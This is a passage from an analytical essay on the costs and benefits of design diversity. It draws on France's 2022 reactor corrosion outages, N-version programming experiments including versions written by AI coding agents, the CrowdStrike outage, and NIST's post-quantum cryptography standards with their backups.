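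Evidence from outside France suggests the same. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that costs fell continuously in South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs every plant. The institute favours nuclear power and acknowledges that many other factors may explain the trend.

### Cracks in a backup cooling system

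In October 2021 EDF was carrying out a ten-year inspection of Civaux 1, an N4 reactor in western France. Ultrasonic tests picked up signs of damage in the safety injection system, which pumps water into the core if the normal cooling water leaks out. The signs were near two welds, one on either side of a bend, in each of the system's four lines. An inspection in 2011 had found nothing there, according to EDF (2023).

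EDF cut out sections of pipe, and laboratory tests showed stress corrosion, which is cracking in metal under tension in a corrosive environment. The regulator, ASN, explains that engineers knew about stress corrosion from other parts of the fleet but had not expected it here, because they considered the stainless steel in these pipes resistant. The usual inspections were designed to detect cracks from another cause, repeated heating and cooling. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors at Chooz had earlier seen signs of the corrosion and dismissed them as false readings.

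EDF stopped Civaux 2 in November and found similar signs. In mid-December it shut both reactors at Chooz, so the whole N4 series was out of service at the start of winter. By January tests had also found the corrosion at Penly 1, which belongs to a different series, the P'4. During 2022 EDF closed about fifteen reactors, or kept them closed longer, to look for cracks.

After more than 110 laboratory examinations, EDF and the regulator concluded that the main causes were the pipe layout and stresses from temperature changes. In a long horizontal section, hot water can settle above cold water, so the top of the pipe expands more than the bottom and strains the metal. Welding made this worse by hardening the steel and adding tension, according to EDF (2025). The four N4 and twelve P'4 reactors were the most susceptible because of their pipe layouts.

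EDF replaced the susceptible sections on the N4 reactors with pipes of the same steel along the same route, according to IRSN (2023), the regulator's technical adviser. This removed the cracks but kept the layout that had helped cause them, so safety still depends on good welds and regular inspection. EDF also decided to replace the vulnerable pipes on the P'4 reactors by the end of 2023 without waiting to find cracks in each one, and developed an ultrasonic test that can measure a crack's depth.

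### How much output the corrosion cost

French reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022, down from 360.7 TWh in 2021, according to *Bilan électrique 2022* (2023), the annual review by the grid operator RTE. In October 2021, EDF expected an average of 44.9 gigawatts (GW) to be available in August 2022, but the actual average was 26.4 GW. On 28 August, the worst day, 65% of the fleet's capacity was out of service.

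Corrosion was one of several causes. Of the 61.4 GW installed, routine maintenance and a long-planned refurbishment programme took out an average of 10.5 GW over the year, maintenance delayed by the Covid pandemic took out 2.8 GW, and other breakdowns and overruns took out 3.9 GW. RTE attributes 10.2 GW to corrosion, but this is an upper limit because it includes every overrun at the reactors EDF inspected for cracks, whatever the reason. Compared with a normal year in 2017–2019, corrosion accounts for up to 85% of the extra lost capacity.

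RTE's breakdown leaves out output lost to strikes. RTE (2022) reported that reactor availability that autumn was slightly below forecast because routine maintenance had overrun, not because of the corrosion work.

France got through the year without power cuts. It imported 16.8 TWh more electricity than it exported, whereas in 2021 it had net exports of 44.3 TWh. Weather-adjusted consumption in November and December was about 9% below its usual level. Imports from neighbours with different mixes of power plants provided some of the diversity that France's own fleet lacked.

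EDF's *2022 Management Report* (2023) estimates that lower nuclear output reduced the company's operating profit before depreciation by €29.1 billion, because EDF had to buy replacement electricity during the gas crisis. Nuclear output rose by 41.4 TWh in 2023, reversing about half of the earlier fall.

### Savings against losses

A rough estimate can compare this loss with what standardisation saved. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's index averaged 0.47 in France and 0.15 in the United States. If their results are right, American levels of diversity would have made French reactors about 42% more expensive. The audited costs of the 58 reactors total €73 billion in 2010 euros, so standardisation would have saved about €31 billion.

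The first three rows of the table show how much this depends on the choice of model. The other rows give the 2022 loss in 2010 euros, assuming prices rose by 20% between those years, and attribute 85% of it to corrosion.

| Estimate | Billions of 2010 euros |
|---|---|
| Saving, main model | 31 |
| Saving, model that also allows for patents | 15 |
| Saving, same model with a weak direct effect of uniformity on cost | 6 |
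| Loss in 2022 from lower nuclear output, EDF's estimate | 24 |
| Loss in 2022 from corrosion | 21 |
| The same lost output at 2021 electricity prices | 6 |

The direct effect in the third row counts against standardisation, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. All three savings also depend on applying a result drawn largely from changes within each country to the difference between the countries.

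Only part of the €21 billion should be set against the savings, because a diverse fleet would also have had faults, though smaller and more frequent ones. The same outages spread over ordinary years might have cost about €6 billion at 2021 prices. Having them all at once therefore added about €15 billion, much of it because a gas crisis happened to occur in the same year.

On this basis, the savings from standardisation far exceed the loss on the main model, roughly equal it on the second and fall short of it on the third. But EDF made the savings decades before the loss. If the typical saving dates from 1985 and earned 3% a year above inflation, it would have tripled by 2022, and even the lowest estimate would slightly exceed €15 billion. The estimate also leaves out the savings from learning and from lower interest during construction.

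It also leaves out some costs of standardisation, such as the higher prices that French customers and neighbouring countries paid and the risk of power cuts in a cold winter. More seriously, the cracks were in a system meant to prevent a nuclear accident. EDF found them in time, but a shared fault that first appeared in an emergency could do far more damage than a year of lost output. The savings from standardisation probably did exceed the cost of the 2022 outages, but one such episode is little evidence of how often a worse one might occur.

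### Whether identical reactors are easier to repair

Supporters of standardisation can reply that it also speeds up the response to a fault. Once EDF had found cracks at Civaux 1, it knew which reactors to check next and where to look. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* argues that replacing all the pipes on the P'4 reactors allowed an industrial approach with more efficient scheduling. In a fleet of one-off designs, engineers might have had to investigate each reactor separately.

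Nuclear Engineering International reports that in May 2022 EDF's deputy head of nuclear generation told investors the repairs had "no standard timing" because the work depended on each reactor's condition. The four N4 reactors produced no electricity in 2022. Standardisation seems to have helped more with finding the fault than with fixing it quickly.

The fleet was also less uniform than its reputation suggests. The sixteen most susceptible reactors make up about 35% of its capacity. The 900-megawatt reactors, which make up nearly half, had different pipe layouts and largely escaped the fault, although EDF stopped some of them for checks. If every French reactor had shared the N4 layout, the country might have risked losing most of its electricity supply.

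This is a good argument for having several series, but it doesn't show that EDF should have changed its designs more often. The newer layouts introduced the weakness. If EDF had kept building 900-megawatt reactors, it would have avoided this fault and had a more uniform fleet. That would have been luck, since nobody knew which layout was safer in this respect. A fault in the 900-megawatt design would then have affected the whole fleet.

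### Spare capacity as an alternative

Engineers may not have foreseen corrosion in these pipes, but the regulator had warned electricity planners about this kind of event long before. In April 2013 its chairman, Pierre-Franck Chevet, called the simultaneous shutdown of several reactors "plausible", according to Enerzine. A month later ASN (2013) issued a formal opinion that France needed enough spare capacity to cover a generic fault, meaning one that several reactors share.

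The margin was still thin. Before the pandemic, RTE had forecast that the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23 would be tight even without a generic fault. In its report on 2022, ASN repeated its call for margins and cited the corrosion as an example of the problem.

A utility that keeps spare plants of a different kind can still save money with standard designs, without having to guess which part will fail. At an assumed €700 per kilowatt, enough gas turbines to replace the 10.2 GW lost to corrosion would cost about €7 billion. This is far less than EDF lost in 2022, but the owner would also have to maintain plants that stood idle in most years.

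Gas turbines would have done less to protect France from high prices. EDF reported an average forward gas price of about €83 per megawatt-hour in 2022. At that price, fuel for a turbine that converts 40% of the energy in gas into electricity would have cost about €207 per megawatt-hour of electricity, nearly double the average French electricity price in 2021. That is well below the €357 that EDF lost on each missing megawatt-hour, but the extra demand for gas would have pushed its price higher.

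France's plans for new reactors rely even more on standardisation. In February 2022 President Macron called for six reactors of a new design, the EPR2, with an option for eight more. The plan is partly a reaction to Flamanville 3, the first French reactor of the earlier EPR design, which took 17 years and cost more than €23 billion instead of the planned €3.2 billion. *French Lessons* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, reports that the French now want designs that are easier to build, with fewer and simpler components.

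If France builds all fourteen new reactors at the planned 1.6 GW each, their combined capacity will be about 22 GW, slightly more than that of the sixteen reactors most susceptible to the corrosion. The new reactors' share of French nuclear capacity will grow as older ones close. For now, the government wants to keep every existing reactor running unless there is a safety problem. Keeping them running also preserves the differences between the series.

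Much of the protection against another generic fault will therefore have to come from outside the nuclear fleet. France added a record 5 GW of wind and solar power in 2022, and RTE says the country needs to double the capacity of its links with neighbouring grids by 2035. RTE also runs a system that warns consumers up to three days ahead when supply is likely to be short, so they can cut or delay their use. These measures would help with many kinds of failure, but imports depend on the neighbours having power to spare, and wind and solar output depends on the weather.

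## Software written several times over, and software shared by everyone

The French reactors shared a pipe layout, but each had its own welds and operating history. Copies of a program are identical, and Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), pointed out that copying software also copies its dormant faults. Running a program on three computers therefore protects against a broken chip, but not against a fault in the program.

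In the late 1970s Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a way round this. Several teams write the same program from one specification, without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, at least two fail on the same input only about three times in a million. The vote would then fail less than 1/300 as often as a single version.

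### The Knight–Leveson experiment

That calculation depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any textbook but could not discuss the project with each other.

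Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong.

Most of the programs were very good. The average version failed about 700 times in a million.

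| Failures in one million tests | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1–99 | 8 |
| 100–999 | 9 |
| 1,000–2,999 | 3 |
| 9,656 | 1 |

At these rates, if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. The result was 100.5 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

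Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. Some unshared faults were simple slips. One programmer used the wrong index for a coordinate, which made the program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults were usually more obscure and came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its results. Others, testing whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two angles at which this happens. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

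Voting still helped a good deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, report that a vote among three versions failed on average about 37 times in a million, 19 times less often than the average single version. But if the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been only about once in a million. Much of the benefit came from outvoting the worst version. When that version is excluded, the improvement falls from 19 times to 11.

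The programs were short, about 1,000 lines at most, and most of the students had little professional experience. Experience may not have helped much, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and three of his former students argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" instead of N-version programming done properly. They said that six teams at UCLA, using a stricter method, had produced versions with very few identical faults.

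In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had never tested independence, because it had counted identical faults rather than the tests on which versions failed together. Different faults can make versions fail on the same input, and many of the faults behind the shared failures in the 27 programs looked unrelated. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these faults in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

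The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long, while UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document specified which algorithms and variables to use, which made the programs more alike. A voter can compare intermediate results only if every version calculates them, so checking more of them leaves less room for the versions to differ.

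The critics had a better point about what counts as failure. A vote gives a wrong answer only if the faulty versions agree, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the versions were wrong. The difference matters if the system has a safe way to stop. In Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. An aircraft can't stop safely in mid-flight, so it needs an answer unless it has a backup.

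A later study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), settled the question of independence. NASA and four universities produced 20 versions of another program by a method close to UCLA's and ran about 920,000 tests. The team, which included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, again rejected independence.

### Why separate teams fail together

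Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two programmers working separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

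If two versions of a program failed independently, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input would be the square of the mean failure probability. The true probability also includes the variance in failure probability across inputs, so it is higher unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input (θ = 0.5), and no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and a hundred times the figure for independent failures. This happens because one version fails only when the input is hard, and the other then has a 50% chance of failing too.

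The table keeps the failure rate of a single version at 0.5% and varies how concentrated the difficulty is.

| Hard inputs | θ on hard inputs | One version fails | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

When θ is 0.5 on the hard inputs, a majority vote of three versions is no better than a single version. Above 0.5 it is worse, because most programmers make the mistake and their versions tend to outvote the correct ones. Two versions do better than three here because of the table's assumption that either one can act alone, as when either of two channels can shut down a reactor.

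The model also explains why N-version programming gives little protection against ignorance. If the specification omits a situation because nobody thought of it, nearly every team will omit it too, so θ is close to 1. Extra versions protect against mistakes in implementing the specification, which is a narrower problem.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) and let the teams use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. If the methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

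P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, versions written by the two methods can fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, again with θ = 0.5. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the versions never fail together. If a tenth of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the versions fail together on 0.025% of inputs. This is a tenth of the rate for two versions using the same method, but ten times the rate expected if failures were independent. The methods would match the independent rate if they shared only 1% of their hard inputs.

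For software versions to fail together less often than independent versions would, they must therefore be written using methods with almost completely different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one only in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) call that experiment rather contrived and think nobody could yet justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They think it is reasonable to expect some benefit from different methods when either of two versions can act alone. When three versions vote, however, mixing methods can make the result worse, even if the methods are equally good on average.

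### More versions or more testing

Three versions of a program cost about three times as much to code as one, but less than three times as much overall, because the teams share a specification and testers can check the versions against each other. Designing the voter and coordinating the teams add to the cost. The same money could instead pay for more testing of one version.

Experts disagree about whether it is better to write several versions of a program or one good one. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports Lui Sha's argument that, on a fixed budget, a single well-made version is almost always the better choice. Hatton concluded in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997) that several versions are more reliable and pay for themselves in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

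Hatton's argument depends on voting remaining useful as the versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst of the 27 Knight–Leveson programs one at a time. The benefit of voting fell at first and then rose, often to 40 times or more. But in the NASA data, the benefit tended to shrink as the versions got better. In the conditions where single versions failed least often, about 38 times in a million, voting only halved the failures. Nobody can yet predict which pattern a new project will follow.

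Testing also has limits. The first faults to appear are usually those that cause the most failures, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large IBM systems, a third of the faults found were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. A second version could mask many faults like these. Some early evidence suggests that extensive testing tends to miss the faults that the versions share, perhaps because test designers overlook the same cases as the programmers.

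It is also hard to prove that a particular set of versions is good enough. To be 99% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, an assessor needs to see it handle about 46,000 demands without a failure, however many versions the system contains. The target for aircraft controls is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish that versions fail independently at that level.

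For ordinary software, a clear specification and more testing are probably a better use of resources than extra versions. Extra versions make more sense when a failure could kill people and further testing finds few faults, since they also protect against one version turning out unexpectedly bad.

### Use in aircraft and railways

Aviation and railways were early adopters of diverse software. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and the A320, A330 and A340 families also use diverse software in their flight controls. In a 2005 presentation, Airbus listed two dissimilar types of flight-control computer as its protection against design and manufacturing errors. Regulators did not rely on the software diversity when they certified these aircraft, so it was an additional safeguard. Several European railways have used diverse programs for signalling and control.

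Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design in such systems. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a single very good version might have had the same record.

Boeing used different processors in its 777 but decided against diverse software. It thought that keeping the software teams apart would restrict their contact with the system engineers, making mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. This is a strong objection to diverse software, because such mistakes affect every version.

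More recent standards allow the technique. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) describes diversity as established in nuclear safety and aviation, and notes that the car safety standard ISO 26262 highly recommends it for the most critical functions.

### Versions written by AI

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that cost was the main reason the method stayed within safety-critical work, and that AI has now made extra versions cheap. The remaining question is whether AI-written versions fail independently.

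Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Twenty-seven of those 48 made no mistakes in a million tests, a much better record than the students'. But two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

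The 21 faulty versions form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' models.

Having three versions vote on each answer cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence for the method, but most of the improvement comes from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single version would have failed only about 173 times. Voting also raised the chance of having no failures from 56% to 68%, a useful but modest gain.

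Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and scored their reliability from 0 to 1. A single program averaged 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five, less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped slightly, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

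Yet votes among versions from one model were more reliable overall, scoring 0.92 with three versions compared with 0.90 when the versions came from different models, probably because the better models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests. A developer who added weaker models for diversity could therefore end up with a less reliable system. Many of the twelve models were small or already dated, so these scores understate what AI can do now, but better models will not necessarily fail more independently.

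### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Most organisations run the same software as thousands of others and have no second version to fall back on. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total, but these included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

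CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected only the machines that had not yet installed it. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. A technician had to start each of these in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and often had to find an encryption key first. Six days later, about 97% of the affected systems were running again.

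The damage would have been limited by a staged release, in which the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines and waits to see what happens before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged release is a form of reversibility, because the supplier can still cancel the update for every machine that has not received it.

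CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, but it sent this kind of file, which helps Falcon recognise new attacks, to all customers at once. A staged release would have left most customers exposed to those attacks for longer. A short trial also misses faults that take months to appear.

In 2003 the security specialist Dan Geer and six colleagues warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture in which one attack could disable most of the world's computers. They proposed that no operating system should run more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, not an attack, but it fits their argument. Falcon also runs on Apple and Linux machines, which were unaffected because the faulty file was only for Windows. An airline with half its check-in desks on another system could have kept those desks open.

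The usual argument for a single product is that it makes known faults easier to patch, which is true as long as the machines can still receive the correction. Staff have only one system to learn and one correction reaches every machine, while an organisation with several systems has to keep all of them secure. In July 2024, however, a faulty update stopped machines from downloading the repair. Releasing updates in stages keeps most of the advantages of a single product and adds some diversity, because for a few hours some machines run the new version while the rest still run the old one.

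## Encryption standards with a second method in reserve

When the mathematics behind an encryption method has a weakness, engineers have to replace the method, because they can't correct the mathematics as they would a faulty program. The US government has prepared for this by choosing standards that rest on different kinds of mathematics, so that one can take over if another fails.

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even if someone reads every message between them. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the calculation is multiplication. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

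Nobody has proved that the reverse calculation must be hard. People believe it is because many good mathematicians have tried and failed to find an easy way to do it, so one new idea could suddenly remove the protection. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a large quantum computer to break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods now used for many of the same purposes. No existing quantum computer is large enough to do this, but in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for "post-quantum" methods that could withstand such a machine.

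Cryptographers know that any method may fail and roughly what would happen if it did, so in Stirling's terms they face uncertainty about the outcome. They are ignorant of the cause, because nobody has yet thought of the idea that would break the method.

### What NIST chose

NIST finished three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points. ML-KEM is for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Their security relies on a hard problem, which is roughly to find the grid point nearest to a given spot in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, makes signatures from hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. NIST also selected another lattice-based signature, FN-DSA, for standardization.

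In March 2025 NIST added HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC is based on error-correcting codes, which engineers normally use to repair garbled data. Dustin Moody, who leads the project, said that "it's essential to have a fallback in case ML-KEM proves to be vulnerable" (NIST, 2025). He still recommended ML-KEM for general use.

The backups matter because the main standards are so similar. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA all use the same kind of structured lattice, whose repeating pattern makes the methods efficient. Three of the five selected methods could therefore share a weakness, much as most American corn hybrids shared T cytoplasm. Unlike the seed companies, NIST recognised the shared trait and chose backups without it.

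But the backup for key exchange is not ready. NIST expected to publish a draft of the HQC standard within about a year and a final version in 2027, but its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page, updated on 27 October 2026, lists no draft. NIST has no current plans for any other key-exchange backup, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). If someone had broken ML-KEM in 2026, the United States would have had no finished post-quantum standard of its own to replace it.

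The rules for the most sensitive American systems allow even less diversity. The National Security Agency (NSA) specifies ML-KEM and ML-DSA for them and does not approve SLH-DSA, though it allows other hash-based signatures for software updates.

### Candidates that failed

In February 2022, Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature method that was then one of NIST's finalists, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. On 5 July that year, NIST advanced SIKE, a key-exchange method, to a fourth round of study. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

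HAWK, another candidate for signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The loss is severe because key strength is measured in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such an attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys.

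Of the fifteen methods that reached NIST's third round in July 2020, attackers completely broke two, Rainbow and SIKE, within about two years. That rate of 13% is a rough guide to how often surprises come, and it probably overstates the danger to the final standards, since NIST favoured methods that people had studied for longer. But organisations keep encryption standards for decades, and on this record it would be unwise to assume that every one will last.

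The broken methods also came from three different areas of mathematics. None was in wide use, so the failures did little harm. NIST's slow public competition was itself a hedge, because it gave attackers years to find weaknesses before anyone depended on the methods.

### The discoveries of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, the basis of NIST's main standards. A panel of outside cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It is much slower than previously known attacks, which are also impractical.

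The result is still a warning, because enlarging structured lattices in a certain way would increase their security much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will ever threaten the standards. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

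The AI companies had told the US government first. On 2 December three US agencies announced that the companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat. The most recent coverage, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 6 December 2026), takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

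Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA.

If the companies are right, this is one of the better examples of diversity protecting against a surprise. NIST began looking for new mathematics in 2016 because of quantum computers. Ten years later, that mathematics offered a way to avoid weaknesses that AI models had found and that had nothing to do with quantum computers.

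### The price of the reserve

HQC's main drawback is the amount of data the computers must send. To agree on a key, one computer sends a public key and the other replies with a ciphertext, which contains the secret in encrypted form. The table shows how many bytes each must send at the lowest security level. The figures come from *Round 4 (Code-based KEMs) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, a comment to NIST from the telecoms company Ericsson. BIKE is another code-based method that NIST considered.

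| Method | Public key | Ciphertext | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | 800 | 768 | 1,568 |
| BIKE | 1,541 | 1,573 | 3,114 |
| HQC | 2,249 | 4,481 | 6,730 |
| ML-KEM and HQC together | 3,049 | 5,249 | 8,298 |

HQC needs 4.3 times as many bytes as ML-KEM. An ordinary internet packet carries about 1,500 bytes, so an ML-KEM key fits into one packet while an HQC key needs two. HQC also takes several times as much computation, although both run in well under a millisecond on a laptop. The extra 5 kilobytes hardly matter for a web page of a megabyte or more, but they matter more for a battery-powered sensor that sends a few bytes at a time over a slow radio link.

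Ericsson wanted a method of BIKE's type as the backup, and BIKE needs less than half as many bytes as HQC. But NIST had more confidence in HQC's security analysis and accepted the larger size. This seems the right choice for a reserve, since people will need it only when something else has already gone wrong.

The reserve method for signatures also takes more space. An SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 bytes for ML-DSA. In April 2026 NIST proposed further versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of messages.

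A second method also requires work regardless of how much people use it. Software companies have to write and test it, protect it against attacks that measure a chip's timing or power use, and maintain it for decades. Cryptographers have to keep trying to break it, because a reserve that nobody studies offers little assurance. Their work on HQC leaves them less time to study ML-KEM.

### Hybrid encryption

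Two computers can also use both methods at once instead of keeping the second in reserve. In hybrid encryption, they agree on one secret with each method and combine the two secrets into a single key. An attacker who breaks only one method still lacks the other secret and cannot calculate the key.

Cloudflare has combined elliptic curves with Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, since 2022, according to heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. The elliptic-curve exchange typically adds only 64 bytes, and it protects users if somebody finds a non-quantum attack on ML-KEM. But a large quantum computer would break the elliptic curves, leaving only ML-KEM, and undisclosed weaknesses may compromise the curves sooner.

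Both methods in a hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would be post-quantum, but the hybrid would take up 8,298 bytes, more than five times the size of ML-KEM alone. Ericsson had no concrete plans to use such a combination and wanted a code-based method only as a backup. The CIRG panel encourages hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics, and wants NIST to standardise more kinds of method "even at some cost in efficiency".

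The case for using a hybrid from the start is strongest for secrets that have to last. Spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it after someone breaks the method. Switching to HQC at that point would protect new messages but not the recorded ones, just as a ban on CFCs does not remove the gas already in the air. A hybrid would have protected the recorded messages as long as its other method held.

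Switching methods late usually does less harm with signatures than with key exchange, because a forger has to break the method while people still accept it. The exception is equipment that can't easily be updated, such as a satellite with a signature check built into its hardware. NIST has finished an alternative to lattices for signatures but not yet for key exchange, where a late switch can't undo the damage.

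### Changing methods quickly

Cryptographic agility, a form of flexibility, is the ability to replace an encryption method without rebuilding the system that uses it. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that agility has become a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. An agile system keeps the choice of method separate from the rest of the software and has enough memory and bandwidth for larger keys.

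Agile systems are more complicated because two connecting computers must tell each other which methods they support and choose one they share. An attacker who can alter these messages may trick them into choosing the weakest, which is called a downgrade attack. Every old method kept for compatibility is therefore a possible target. In 2015 researchers demonstrated a downgrade attack called Logjam, which made web connections use deliberately weak keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s.

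Designers can reduce this danger by removing old methods promptly and making both computers verify the whole negotiation, as the current web encryption protocol does. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, goes further and offers no choice of methods, which makes it simpler to check. But if one of its methods fails, every user has to install a new version. That design is reasonable for a small program whose users update often, but it would be a poor choice for a power station or a car.

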